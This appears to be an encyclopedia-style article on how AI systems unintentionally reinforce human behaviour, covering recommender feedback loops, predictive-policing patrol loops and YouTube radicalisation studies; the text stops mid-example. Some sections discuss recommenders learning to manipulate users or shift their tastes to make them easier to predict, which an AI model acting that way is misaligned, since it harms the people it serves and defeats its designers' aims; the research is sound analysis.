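# Unintended Reinforcement of Human Behaviour by AI Systems

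## What it means for an AI system to strengthen behaviour unintentionally

Unintended reinforcement of human behaviour by AI systems happens when software learns from what people do and leads them to do more of it, without anyone intending it to. Researchers have looked for the effect in software that directs police patrols, in video and social media feeds, and in conversations with chatbots. The strength of the evidence and the sense in which the effect is unintended both vary a good deal between these cases.

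In spring 2022, for example, a Chinese short-video app with more than 400 million daily users ran a campaign to persuade people to stop watching and go to sleep. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded clips, most of them under thirty seconds, telling viewers that it was late. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the app's recommender system (software that chooses or orders items by predicting how a user will respond) gave these clips a small boost in some users' feeds. Each user received at most one boosted clip. In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) compared 100,000 users whom the platform had randomly assigned to the boost with 100,000 who were not assigned to it. During the campaign week, the first group's late-night use was 14.75% higher than the second's, and its total use was 2.18% higher. Eight weeks later, its late-night use was still 3.6% higher.

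Luo and colleagues attribute the result to gaps in the app's data. Before the campaign, the recommender had rarely shown some users celebrity entertainment, so it had little evidence that they would watch it. These users' responses to the reminders supplied that evidence. The feed then moved towards games, anime, sport and celebrity videos and away from books and current affairs, and it stayed there for weeks after the boost ended. The researchers infer this learning from the videos the app served and the ones people played.

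### Reinforcement and reinforcement learning

Psychologists define reinforcement by its result. The online textbook page *Reinforcement* gives the standard definition of a reinforcer, which is any stimulus that increases the frequency or probability of the behaviour it follows. The person who supplies the stimulus need not want the behaviour. A parent who hands a screaming child a sweet, hoping for quiet, reinforces screaming if the child screams more often next week. If the screaming does not increase, the sweet was not a reinforcer, even if the child enjoyed it. The same idea extends to beliefs, so reinforcement here means a rise in how often, or how strongly, a person does or believes something because of what followed it.

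Reinforcement learning, by contrast, is a method of training software. The system produces outputs, receives a numerical score for each, and adjusts itself so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. The name comes from psychology, but the learner is a machine. Either kind of reinforcement can occur without the other. A recommender trained only to predict clicks, without reinforcement learning, may still strengthen a habit in its users, while a program that learns chess by playing against itself may not affect anyone's habits.

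### The feedback loop

A feedback loop connects the software to the habit: the system's output changes people's behaviour, and that behaviour becomes the system's next input. For example, when someone watches a football clip to the end at midnight, the app records the viewing. It predicts from this and earlier records that they will watch other football clips, so it puts more football in their feed. Then it records what they do with the new feed, and the cycle starts again.

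Unlike the first record, the second is partly a product of the app. The person now has more football to watch, and may watch more for that reason alone. The app also collects no responses to the videos it left out. Luo and colleagues describe how this can keep a feed from changing, because a system that underestimates someone's interest in a subject rarely shows them that subject, and so rarely gets the evidence that would correct the estimate. *Human-AI coevolution* (Pedreschi, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2025) treats the cycle as potentially endless, since each round of training uses choices that earlier recommendations influenced.

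Feedback loops can weaken behaviour as well as strengthen it. When a search engine answers a question well, the person no longer needs to search and leaves. Engineers call this negative feedback. In positive feedback, a change strengthens its own cause, as when watching one recommended video makes a viewer more inclined to watch another. Small early differences can then grow very large. In MusicLab, a 2006 experiment that used no personalisation or sophisticated AI, participants chose among songs by unknown artists, which the site ranked by earlier downloads. A few songs received most of the downloads, but the most popular songs varied widely between identical copies of the site. The songs' quality, as measured in a control condition without the ranking, was a poor predictor of their success.

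### Why a proxy can reward the wrong thing

A feedback loop amplifies whatever the system selects for, and the system selects for what it can measure. Engineers cannot directly measure whether an article was worth reading, so they use a proxy objective, a measurable quantity such as clicks that the system maximises in place of what its makers or users want. Suppose that ten readers in a hundred click on a plain headline and all ten are glad they did, while fifteen click on a lurid one and only five are glad. A system that maximises clicks will choose the lurid headline. Nobody intended it to favour articles that readers regret opening, but it does so because its data include clicks and not regret.

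Burr, Cristianini and Ladyman (2018), in *An Analysis of the Interaction Between Intelligent Software Agents and Human Users*, put this problem in a general form. They consider a program that has a model of its surroundings, takes actions towards a goal and updates the model as it goes. They borrow the standard formula for rational choice:

EU(a, s) = Σ P(s′ | a, s) · U(a, s′)

The expected utility of an action in a given situation is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes to whoever is choosing, each multiplied by the outcome's probability. The best action is the one with the highest expected utility. Burr and colleagues consider a program whose reward depends on what a person does next. The program acts, the person responds, the program updates its model, and the cycle repeats. The person is also choosing, with their own options, beliefs and values.

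This gives the program several ways to raise its own score. It can narrow the person's options, as with an advertisement the viewer cannot skip (coercion). It can misdescribe an option, as clickbait does (deception). It can offer something the person values in return for the click, so that both sides gain (trading). Or it can exploit a predictable bias, for instance by the order in which it lists the options (nudging). All four concern the next action. Burr and colleagues also describe what they call second-order effects, in which the person's beliefs or values may change over a long period because people also learn from what rewards them. Such a change does not directly raise the program's score. It is a by-product of many rounds of pursuing the next click, and it alters the responses from which the program learns.

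The program can do all this without understanding the person or even calculating the formula. Burr and colleagues point out that a learning system may by chance find a rule of thumb that works and keep using it. From a click, the system can learn that an item was rewarding enough to click on, but not why. They illustrate this with a 2012 experiment in which a machine learning program compared popular and unpopular articles from the same news section on the same day. Using only titles and short descriptions, it learned what BBC readers tended to click on. When the researchers used the scoring rule it had learned to rank 33 news outlets, the Daily Mirror, the Daily Mail and the Sun ranked above the BBC.

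Burr and colleagues suggest that such systems may be learning what people cannot resist instead of what they want. The experiment also allows a milder interpretation, in which someone chooses the BBC for its reliability and still enjoys the lightest story on the page. Clicks within one outlet's menu are weak evidence about which outlet the reader would choose. The experiment also did not test whether anyone's taste had changed. Burr and colleagues concede that a person may have no single "real" goal for the software to discover, and they judged the evidence of their time too limited to settle whether these systems cause addiction. Their framework shows how an effect could arise, but experiments are needed to measure its size.

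Lerman (2026), in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, calls the same gap "functional misalignment", a structural mismatch between what a system optimises, which is observable behaviour, and what people "want, need or value". "Functional" here means that the system is working as its makers designed it. Lerman argues that a system that optimises for predictable behaviour will favour fast, emotional reactions over considered judgements, because those reactions are more frequent and more consistent, and so easier to predict.

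If that is right, neither more click data nor a more accurate model would solve the problem, because the data would add to the wrong signal and the model would optimise for the wrong target more efficiently. Luo and colleagues describe the later feeds in the sleep campaign as a better match between videos and viewers, and measured by viewing time they were. Lerman's argument raises the question of whether people who were awake at 3 a.m. wanted a better match, which viewing logs cannot show. However, Lerman's paper is a theoretical synthesis, and its central premise, that reactive behaviour dominates the data, probably holds more firmly for a fast-moving video feed than for, say, the purchase of a washing machine.

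### Four senses of "unintended"

People who call an effect of an AI system unintended may mean any of four things:

1. The effect is absent from the system's objective. Nothing in the quantity that the system maximises stands for it.
2. The designers did not aim at it. They were trying to achieve something else.
3. The designers did not foresee it.
4. The designers foresaw it and accepted it, as a doctor who prescribes a painkiller accepts that it may make the patient drowsy.

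Here, an "unintended effect" is one that the designers did not aim at, whether or not they foresaw it. People often use "unintended" to mean "unforeseen", which can benefit a company by making a harm it knew about look like an accident.

The sleep campaign's effect on late-night viewing was unintentional in some senses but not others. The campaign's stated aim was to reduce late-night viewing, so the increase was contrary to that aim. However, the recommender scored videos partly by each user's predicted viewing time, with weights that reflected the platform's business goals, so longer viewing was close to what the software was maximising. If the platform had read these results and run the same campaign again, it would have foreseen and accepted the second increase.

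An objective can also favour an effect that it doesn't specify. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, consider a system that engineers judge by how accurately it predicts clicks. The system can improve by making better predictions or by changing its audience to be easier to predict, and the engineers haven't specified which it should do. In simulations, the researchers trained recommenders in the ordinary way, then added an outer layer of training that repeatedly replaced the worst performers with copies of the best. The simulated users' interests then drifted earlier, faster and further, even though the measure of performance stayed the same. The researchers had built the possibility of drift into their simulation, so the result doesn't show how much real users drift, but it shows that a technical change with no apparent bearing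 on users can alter how a system affects them.

In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) also distinguish incentive from intent. A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so would raise its reward during training, though it may never act on that incentive because it lacks the data or capacity. They reserve "intent" for systems that reliably act as if they were planning for the result, and they insist that the word implies nothing about a mind and does not relieve designers of responsibility. Who should answer for an effect that nobody aimed at is a separate dispute, which theories of responsibility address.

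### Reflecting, attracting or strengthening

An AI system can strengthen a behaviour unintentionally only if it strengthens the behaviour at all. Suppose 100 of a news app's 1,000 readers click mainly on angry political articles, and a year later the share has doubled from 10% to 20%. This increase could have happened in three quite different ways.

The app may simply reflect its readers. After an election, another 100 became angrier, and they would have done so with any app or none. Or the app may attract and keep people who already have the tendency. If 500 calm readers left in disgust, the original 100 now make up a fifth of the 500 who remain. Krueger and colleagues note that departures of this kind can appear as an improvement in a recommender's performance, because the remaining audience suits the content. The app strengthens the tendency only in the third case, where it turns 100 readers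 towards furious articles who would otherwise have stayed as they were.

Following the same individuals over time reveals the departures, but it cannot separate reflection from strengthening, because both produce the same record of people who clicked on few angry articles in January and many in December. Carroll and colleagues explain that the starting point is a poor standard of comparison because people change without any outside influence, and some changes that a system causes are welcome, such as learning the news. The standard has to be what the same people would have done otherwise.

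Ignoring that standard can produce large errors. *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data* (2015) estimated that recommendations on Amazon caused only about a quarter of the clicks they received. The other clicks came from shoppers who would have reached the product anyway and used the recommendation as a convenient link. Counting every click would have made the recommender's effect look about four times as large as it was.

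No one can observe the same person both with and without a system, so researchers compare groups. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, and both experience the same events. In the sleep experiment, a public holiday or an influx of users with insomnia would have raised late-night viewing equally in both groups. The lasting gap between them therefore shows that the campaign, and whatever the recommender learned from it, strengthened late-night viewing. It is less clear whether the campaign also changed what people wanted (a preference shift). Luo and colleagues think the recommender uncovered a taste that viewers already had. If so, the app both reflected a preference and strengthened a behaviour.

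Even a good experiment measures only the difference between the groups it compares. The control group in China also had a personalised feed, so the comparison would miss any late-night habit that the ordinary recommender had built up in both groups. There may be no neutral alternative to test against. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) observe in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* that choosing a recommender implicitly means choosing its effects on its users. One benchmark they propose is how users would have changed without the system, which researchers usually have to estimate.

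Outsiders can seldom run such experiments, because the experiments require access to a platform's users and its recommender. According to Pedreschi and colleagues, the data outsiders can get usually record what people chose, but not the recommendations that came before the choice or when the company retrained its system. Simulations can fill in the missing steps, but only by assuming how people respond to what they see, which is often the point in dispute.

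## Predictive policing that sends officers back to the same places

Place-based predictive policing software forecasts where crime will occur, and police departments use the forecasts to decide where to patrol. The software may reinforce the police's own behaviour. Officers find some crimes only because they are there to see them. If the software learns from what they find, it can keep sending them back to the streets they already patrolled.

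The term "predictive policing" became common in the late 2000s, when William Bratton, then chief of the Los Angeles police, began working with federal officials on forecasting crime from data. According to the R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing Part 6*, a favourable but cautious overview from July 2026, forecasting where crime will happen extends hot spot policing, which concentrates patrols on the few places where crime clusters and is supported by some of the strongest evidence in criminology. Other software forecasts which people will offend, and the law treats those forecasts differently.

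### How recorded crime depends on patrols

PredPol, for years one of the largest American vendors, adapted its algorithm from models of earthquakes. Just as an earthquake makes aftershocks nearby more likely, the algorithm assumes that a crime temporarily raises the risk of others in the same place. It estimates the crime rate in an area at time t as

λ(t) = μ + Σ θω · e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

Here μ is the area's background rate, and the sum runs over past incidents at times tᵢ. Each incident initially raises the rate by θω, and this increase fades at a speed set by ω. Each day, officers go to the areas with the highest estimated rates. PredPol's founders described the system as race-neutral because it used only the type, place and time of past crimes.

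However, the formula counts only recorded incidents, and not all crimes are recorded. Some are recorded because a resident reports them, and others because an officer discovers them. A burgled householder will usually call the police whether or not a patrol is nearby, but a drug user has no reason to. Suppose two neighbourhoods each have 100 drug offences a month, and police detect one in five in the first, which they patrol heavily, and one in fifty in the second, where they seldom go. Police would record 20 offences in the first and 2 in the second.

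### The Oakland simulation

Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, examined what PredPol's published algorithm would do with the drug crimes that police in Oakland, California, recorded in 2010. For a measure of drug use that did not come from the police, they created a synthetic population of simulated residents who matched the city's demographics. They then used a 2011 national health survey to estimate how many drug users lived in each square of a grid.

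Estimated drug use was fairly even across the city, varying mainly with population density. Drug arrests were about 200 times as common around West Oakland and International Boulevard as elsewhere in the city. Residents of both areas were largely non-white and poor. Lum and Isaac ran the algorithm for every day of 2011 and found that it would have targeted Black residents at roughly twice the rate of white residents, although estimated drug use was about the same in both groups.

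So far the software had only carried an existing pattern forward. To test for a feedback loop, Lum and Isaac reran the simulated year, adding 20% to the crimes observed wherever the algorithm sent a patrol and including these extra crimes in the data for later forecasts. Compared with the run without them, the predicted crime rate in the targeted squares rose further and further above the rate elsewhere. The 20% was an assumption and no real officers followed the forecasts, so the simulation shows what would happen if additional patrols found additional crime, but not how much they find.

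Critics objected that PredPol did not forecast drug crime, that it used crime reports instead of arrests, and that people do not always take drugs at home. Lum replied in *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, published by the non-profit Human Rights Data Analysis Group. The pair had chosen drug crime because health surveys offered an independent check, and their data included reports that had not led to an arrest. Lum also argued that the feedback loop did not depend on the estimates of drug use, because the extra crimes police found in targeted areas would distort even a perfectly representative record.

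That last reply is convincing, but the objection about crime reports is still partly right. Lum argued that any police data will be biased, because communities differ in how much they report. That kind of bias can distort a forecast without creating a feedback loop. A loop forms only if patrols change how many crimes are recorded, and they probably do this much less for burglary than for drug possession.

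### The urn model

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) describes the loop with a model simple enough to solve mathematically. A precinct has one officer and two areas, A and B. An urn holds a red ball for each recorded crime in A and a black ball for each one in B. Every day the department draws a ball at random, sends the officer to the matching area and puts the ball back. If the officer discovers a crime there, the department adds another ball of the same colour. The proportion of red balls is therefore both the estimate of A's share of crime and the chance that the officer will go to A the next day.

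Suppose first that the areas have equal crime rates and the urn starts with one ball of each colour. If the officer makes the first discovery in A, the urn then holds two red balls and one black, and the officer will go to A on an average of two days out of three until the next discovery. The next discovery is therefore more likely to be in A. The proportion of red balls eventually settles at a value drawn at random from a beta distribution, whose two parameters are the starting numbers of red and black balls. With one of each, every split is equally likely, so the officer might end up spending 85% of days in A, or 20%, even though the areas have the same crime rate.

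A longer starting record makes the result less random but preserves any bias in that record. Ensign and colleagues started the urn with 609 and 379 balls for the two Oakland areas with the most recorded drug incidents. If both areas had the same true crime rate, the first would still get about 62% of patrols in the long run, give or take a few percentage points. The officer's discoveries could not correct the error, because the officer never sees what happens in one area while patrolling the other.

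Suppose that a visit to A has a 10% chance of uncovering a crime and a visit to B has an 11% chance. Ensign and colleagues' goal is for each area's share of patrols to match its share of crime, which would give B 11/21, or 52.4%. From an evenly divided urn, B supplies 52.4% of the new balls. But once the whole urn is 52.4% black, B gets more visits and supplies 54.8% of the new balls. When the urn reaches 54.8%, B supplies 57.1%. B gains balls both because its crime rate is higher and because it gets more visits, so the additional visits register as still more crime. Ensign and colleagues prove that, with probability 1, the process converges to sending every patrol to B.

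The proof concerns the very long run, and with rates this close the drift is very slow. An urn that began with 100 balls of each colour would typically need trillions of discoveries before B received 90% of patrols. Larger differences speed up the drift, and so does a shorter memory, because recent discoveries then make up more of the record. Ensign and colleagues included both in their Oakland simulations. They gave every ball a 1% chance of disappearing each day and used estimated rates of 3.69 and 2.82 drug incidents a day. Those rates would justify sending 56.7% of patrols to the busier area, but over 1,000 simulated days the share sent there moved towards 100%.

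Reports from residents greatly reduce the problem in this model, because they add balls for both areas wherever the officer is. If reports and discoveries have equal weight, Ensign and colleagues' formula gives the busier Oakland area about 60% of patrols in the long run, instead of 56.7%. But this assumes that residents of both areas report crime in proportion to how much occurs, which they consider generous. They also simulated PredPol's own algorithm, retraining it daily on the previous 180 days of records. Its forecasts varied greatly from one simulated year to another, and it still seemed vulnerable to runaway feedback even when residents reported many of the incidents.

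### Counting discoveries less where police go more

As a correction, Ensign and colleagues propose discarding some discoveries, with a larger share discarded in the areas that get more patrols. After the officer discovers a crime, the department draws a second ball and adds the new ball only if the two drawn balls differ in colour. If 90% of patrols go to A, the department discards 90% of the discoveries made there and 10% of those made in B.

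Over 1,000 days, the officer would make 900 visits to A and 100 to B. At the rates above, these visits would produce about 90 discoveries in A and 11 in B, which makes A look as if it has eight times as much crime. After the correction, about 9 discoveries remain from A and 9.9 from B, which matches the true ratio of 10 to 11. Survey statisticians use the same principle when they give less weight to people who were more likely to be in the sample.

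The correction changes only the data that enter the software, so a department could apply it without access to the vendor's code. When Ensign and colleagues applied it to the simulated PredPol, the forecasts fluctuated around the correct shares. The department would have to know how likely a patrol had been in each area and which incidents its officers had discovered, since incidents reported by residents do not need the correction. The correction also assumes that a visit uncovers crime in proportion to how much crime there is. If officers search people more readily in A than in B, the records left after the correction will still exaggerate crime in A.

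### The Los Angeles trial

The best field evidence comes from a randomised trial in three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department between November 2011 and January 2013. Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018) analysed its arrest records in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* Brantingham and Mohler had helped to develop the algorithm being tested. Each day, the algorithm and a police analyst separately chose twenty target areas measuring 500 by 500 feet, and officers received one of the two maps at random. They did not know that there were two kinds. The algorithm used burglaries, car thefts and thefts from cars reported to the police.

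The racial make-up of arrests did not differ significantly between the two kinds of day (p = 0.70, meaning that chance alone would produce differences at least this large about 70% of the time), and neither did the total number of arrests in any division. Inside the target areas, officers made many more arrests on the algorithm's days: 61 against 33 in one division, 57 against 34 in another and 208 against 102 in the third. Brantingham and colleagues attribute this to the algorithm choosing places with more crime. Arrests per reported crime were about the same in two divisions and lower in the other.

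The trial is good evidence that replacing an analyst with this algorithm did not immediately and drastically change who was arrested, but it could easily have missed a moderate change inside the target areas. In the Southwest division, Black people accounted for 71 of the 102 arrests (70%) in the analysts' areas and 158 of the 208 (76%) in the algorithm's. A rough 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 4 percentage points lower in the algorithm's areas to 17 points higher.

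The trial was also poorly suited to detecting a feedback loop. The algorithm did not learn from arrests, so the additional arrests in its target areas could not influence its next map. Each division used the algorithm's map on some days and the analysts' map on others, so any effect of the patrols on reported crime could influence later maps of both kinds. A bias that built up over months might therefore have appeared on both kinds of day. The trial also compared the algorithm only with analysts, not with patrols spread evenly across the division, so it could have missed an older bias that both shared. The researchers had no data on stops and searches that did not end in arrest. They say their result may not hold for software that uses data on arrests or on offences that police have discretion to pursue.

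For reported burglary, the feedback may be negative instead. If patrols deter burglars, a targeted area will produce fewer reports, its forecast will fall and the patrols will move elsewhere. An earlier analysis of the trial associated average levels of patrolling with a 7.4% fall in crime when officers used the algorithm's maps and a 3.5% fall when they used the analysts' maps, but the estimates were too imprecise to establish that the algorithm did better. Neither the Oakland simulation nor the urn model allows for negative feedback. Runaway feedback is therefore most plausible for offences such as drug possession, which police mostly discover for themselves.

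### PredPol's successors and the law

Evidence about PredPol's use outside experiments came from 5.9 million predictions for 38 American police agencies, which journalists found in an open online storage folder. The Markup's *Crime Prediction Software Promised to Be Free of Biases* (2021) analysed these predictions and concluded that the software perpetuated bias. The company, which had renamed itself Geolitica that March, criticised the analysis but did not dispute that the predictions were authentic. The predictions alone can show which neighbourhoods the software selected, but not whether earlier patrols had caused it to select them.

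In 2023 SoundThinking, the company behind the ShotSpotter gunshot detector, hired Geolitica's engineers and negotiated to acquire its patents and customers. SoundThinking planned to move those customers to its own patrol management product, according to Techdirt's *ShotSpotter Looking To Compound Bad Cop Tech Ideas* (2023), which quotes WIRED. The digital rights group EFF noted that SoundThinking had already bought HunchLab, another major predictive policing product, in 2018. SoundThinking (2025) announced in April that its patrol software, ResourceRouter, had more than doubled its number of customers during 2024.

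Since February 2025, Article 5(1)(d) of the European Union's AI Act has prohibited systems that predict whether a person will commit a crime based solely on profiling or on that person's traits. The European Commission's non-binding *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* place location-based prediction, the kind PredPol sold, outside the ban. One example they give of permitted software is a system that scores areas of a city by past crime rates to help police decide where to patrol. The ban can apply if a system then uses an area's score to profile someone who lives there.

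The guidelines acknowledge that predictions from historical crime data may reinforce biases. But the ban protects individuals from being judged by a profile, and a patrol loop can develop without profiling anyone. Person-based tools that support a human assessment of verifiable facts are not banned, but they count as high-risk and are subject to duties such as human oversight. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed those duties for law enforcement systems, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by the Slovenian regulator AKOS.

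Britain, where the EU's Act does not apply, is expanding place-based methods. In August 2025 the UK government announced a crime map to cover England and Wales by 2030. The next phase will use AI to find the streets where knife crime, theft, antisocial behaviour and violence against women and girls are concentrated, according to Science & Technology in Policing's *UKRI Launch a £50m Research and Innovation Programme* (2026). The Home Office is already giving 27 police forces maps that locate knife crime to within 0.1 square kilometres. Police Professional's *Forces to be given mapping technology to tackle knife crime hotspots* (2026) reported that the mapped areas would receive more patrols, cameras and live facial recognition.

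The risk of a feedback loop in these programmes depends on which records the maps use. *Police.AI*, from the British defence and security think tank RUSI, warns that selectively recorded data can teach predictive tools the wrong patterns. Knife crime includes stabbings, which police often learn about from a victim or a hospital, and knife carrying, which officers often discover by searching people. If a map counts knives found in searches, sending more officers to a hotspot will tend to produce more of the records that made it a hotspot.

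## YouTube recommendations and viewers' existing tastes

YouTube's recommender could reinforce a viewer's taste much as crime-forecasting software could reinforce a pattern of police patrols. The best-known worry is that the recommender leads ordinary viewers to ever more extreme political videos. Others argue that the people who watch such videos went looking for them, and the evidence since 2019 mostly favours this view. There is much less evidence on whether years of recommendations change what people like.

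### Rabbit holes and filter bubbles

In a 2018 New York Times article, the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci wrote that YouTube might be "one of the most powerful radicalizing instruments of the 21st century". She wrote that videos of Donald Trump's rallies led to white supremacist rants, and videos about jogging led to ones about ultramarathons. The claim was plausible because YouTube itself said that recommendations accounted for 70% of viewing time. But viewers would have found some of the recommended videos anyway, just as many Amazon shoppers would have found a product without the recommendation they clicked.

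Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, distinguish two concerns about recommender systems, filter bubbles and rabbit holes. In a filter bubble, the system keeps recommending videos similar to those a person has already watched. In a rabbit hole, the videos also become more extreme. For example, someone who watches a speech against gun control might get ten similar speeches in a filter bubble, while in a rabbit hole the tenth video might claim that the government staged a school shooting.

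Early research was poorly suited to testing either version. *Systematic review: YouTube recommendations and problematic content* (Yesilada and Lewandowsky, 2022) found that most studies had ignored personalisation. Many used a random walk, in which software starts from a chosen video and follows recommended links at random. This shows which videos a person could reach, but hardly anyone browses that way.

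In 2019 YouTube changed its recommender to reduce the spread of videos that came close to breaking its rules. It later said that watch time from recommendations for these videos had fallen by 50%. The main tests of the recommender were all done after this change, and nobody outside the company can rebuild the earlier system to test it.

### Who watches extremist channels

*Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users* (Chen, Nyhan and colleagues, 2022) is a study of 1,181 American adults who agreed to install a browser extension. Between July and December 2020, the extension recorded the videos they watched and the ones YouTube recommended alongside them. The researchers combined existing lists from academics, journalists and campaign groups to label 290 channels "extremist", such as that of the white supremacist David Duke, and 322 "alternative". The second category was broad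 and included Joe Rogan's channel, which accounted for 22% of the time participants spent watching alternative channels.

Only 6% of participants watched any video from an extremist channel, and 15% watched one from an alternative channel. Just 0.6% of participants, about seven people, accounted for 80% of the time spent on extremist channels. People who already subscribed to at least one channel of the same type accounted for 85% of views of extremist videos and 93% of views of alternative ones. About half the views followed a visit to a page outside YouTube, such as a search engine or another social network.

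The researchers also had survey answers from 2018 that measured hostile sexism and racial resentment for 851 participants. Hostile sexism in 2018 strongly predicted viewing in 2020. The researchers' model predicted 0.08 minutes of extremist videos a week for people with the lowest sexism score and 51 minutes for those with the highest. This suggests that the attitude came before the viewing, although YouTube might have helped to form it before 2018.

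Chen and colleagues then counted rabbit holes directly. To qualify, a participant had to:

1. follow a recommendation to an alternative or extremist video;
2. arrive there from a less extreme type of channel;
3. not subscribe to the recommended channel; and
4. not subscribe to any other channel of that type.

Only 3% of participants ever did this, and these events made up 0.01% of video visits. Just 1% of participants reached an extremist channel this way.

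This is good evidence that rabbit holes were rare in late 2020, but the strict definition excludes anyone who subscribed to a channel because of an earlier recommendation. Subscribers to extremist channels received only 45% of the recommendations for extremist videos and made up 49% of the cases in which someone followed one. So in about half of these cases, the person did not subscribe to any extremist channel, though some of these people may have regularly watched alternative channels. Chen and colleagues regard their count as a lower bound, partly because the extension did not work on phones.

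The recommendations looked more like a filter bubble for a small audience. Of the recommendations shown alongside extremist videos, 41% led to another extremist video, but such recommendations were very rare alongside mainstream news or ordinary entertainment.

### What automated accounts see

Browser records show what people watched with recommendations available, but not what they would have watched without them. *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2023) estimated the difference with automated accounts that copied real people's viewing. The researchers chose 125 viewing histories from a large American panel, deliberately including many from heavy viewers of far-right channels. For each history, four accounts first watched the same 60 videos. One account then watched the next 60 videos in the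 person's history. The other three each followed a different rule, choosing the top "up next" video, a random sidebar video or a random homepage video.

After the first 60 videos, YouTube had the same information about all four accounts, so any later gap reflects the difference between the person's choices and the recommender's. Suppose the person's next 60 videos have an average partisan score of 0.15, where zero is neutral, and the "up next" account's videos average 0.10. The person's choices account for the 0.05 difference.

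The gap was small for centrist viewers. For far-right viewers, all three rule-following accounts moved towards more moderate videos than the viewer chose. With the "up next" rule, each additional far-right video among the first 60 widened the gap by about 0.003, so ten would widen it by about 0.03, more than a third of the scale's standard deviation. The rule-following accounts also did not tend to become more partisan as they went on.

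In a second experiment, accounts watched 30 videos from a far-right viewer's history and then switched to a centrist's history. Within about 30 more videos, the sidebar looked like a centrist's. The homepage changed more slowly and still showed some far-right videos after 90. It changed even more slowly when the account had begun with 120 far-right videos. A person trying to stop watching such videos would keep seeing them on the homepage for some time.

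These experiments are strong evidence that passively following YouTube's recommendations in early 2023 did not, on average, lead to more partisan videos, but they are weaker evidence about where partisan tastes come from. The real viewers chose videos while seeing recommendations, perhaps after years of using the site, so their choices did not purely reflect independent taste. The automated accounts had no tastes that recommendations could change, and they compressed several months of viewing into two or three days.

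Other audits found that recommendations do follow a viewer's politics. Liu and colleagues describe one in which Haroon and others used 100,000 automated accounts and concluded that YouTube directed right-wing users to ideologically extreme videos. But the videos became only slightly more extreme along a chain of recommendations. The two findings are compatible, because recommendations can lean to the right and still be more moderate than the videos the viewer would choose.

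An audit of YouTube's short videos, *Simulating User Watch-Time to Investigate Bias in YouTube Shorts Recommendations* (2025), found that watching videos on a geopolitical topic for slightly longer was enough to fill the feed with that topic and reduce its variety. A feed can narrow to one subject in this way without its videos becoming more or less extreme.

In the most recent large audit, *From institutional journalism to political extremes*, Figeac, Le Merrer and colleagues (2026) ran more than 12,000 automated sessions during the 2022 French presidential campaign. Each session began with no viewing history, opened a random video from YouTube's news section and let autoplay choose four more. Of the recommendations for channels that the researchers had linked to a political party, about 99% were for far-left or far-right politicians. This imbalance was present at the first video and grew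 only slightly afterwards, so the sessions provide little support for the rabbit hole theory.

The findings suggest that a newcomer's feed may start out unbalanced, but Figeac and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether the recommender or the available videos caused the imbalance. If the far-left candidate Jean-Luc Mélenchon published more videos that people wanted to watch, even a politically neutral ranking would show him often.

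Audits may also miss influences from outside the site. *Auditing the Impact of Cross-Site Web Tracking on YouTube* (2026) describes an experiment in which automated browsers visit 20 news articles with a particular political slant and then open YouTube. If those articles alter the recommendations, accounts trained only on YouTube give an incomplete picture of a real person's feed.

### Slanted recommendations and opinions

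To test whether recommendations change people's minds, which automated accounts cannot show, Liu and colleagues built a site that resembled YouTube and ran four experiments on it with a total of 8,883 Americans. In the first three, participants started with a video about gun control or the minimum wage. They then chose the next video from four real YouTube recommendations, up to four times. A randomly selected half saw two recommendations on each side of the issue, while for the rest, three of the four were on the same side as the previous video. Participants answered survey questions roughly a week before the session and again immediately after it. Sessions lasted 23 minutes on average.

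The slanted recommendations raised the share of liberal videos that liberals chose by 6 percentage points and lowered the share that conservatives chose by 12. Clicking at random would have produced a shift of about 12 points, so the change in what the site offered can explain both results without any change in taste.

Opinions barely moved in the experiments, which could reliably detect differences of 0.02 to 0.04 on a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative). Most of the estimated effects were statistically indistinguishable from zero. The two exceptions came from the third experiment, on the minimum wage. Slanted recommendations made conservatives 0.03 more conservative and moderates who had started with a conservative video 0.05 more conservative. Neither effect appeared in the second experiment, which covered the same issue with participants from a different source.

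The fourth experiment tested rabbit holes by giving people a fixed sequence of videos about the minimum wage. In some sequences the videos became steadily more extreme, and in others they did not. The escalation had no detectable effect on opinions, but whether the videos were liberal or conservative had a modest effect on moderates.

Together these experiments make a large, immediate effect on opinion unlikely, at least for these two issues, but they cannot rule out a slow one. A shift of 0.05 could matter if it accumulated over hundreds of sessions, or it could disappear by the next day. Researchers have run longer experiments on the feeds of X and Facebook. Liu and colleagues describe a YouTube study that followed more than 2,000 frequent users and found that nudges towards balanced news changed what people watched but had no detectable effect on their attitudes.

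Epstein and Flores (2024), in *The Video Manipulation Effect (VME)*, reached a more worrying conclusion. In two experiments with 1,463 American voters on a simulated YouTube, video sequences favouring one candidate shifted both opinions and voting preferences. A biased sequence is a stronger treatment than one extra slanted option out of four, and the result is closer to Liu and colleagues' finding that moderates responded to which side the videos took. The experiments show that someone who controlled the order of videos might be able to persuade viewers, but they don't show that YouTube's ordinary recommendations do so.

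### How a recommender could gain by changing tastes

There is still a theoretical reason to expect recommenders to change tastes as well as predict them, since a recommender can raise its score by making its users easier to predict or please. Krueger and colleagues call this "auto-induced distributional shift", meaning a change that a system causes in its own input data.

Whether a system learns to do this depends partly on how far into the future its training counts rewards. Suppose an app shows someone one video each evening, either a science documentary or a political rant. At first, the person has a 60% chance of clicking on a documentary and a 50% chance of clicking on a rant. Each rant they see raises their chance of clicking on the next one by 10 percentage points, up to 90%, and lowers their chance of clicking on a documentary by 10 points, down to 20%. Documentaries don't change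 either chance.

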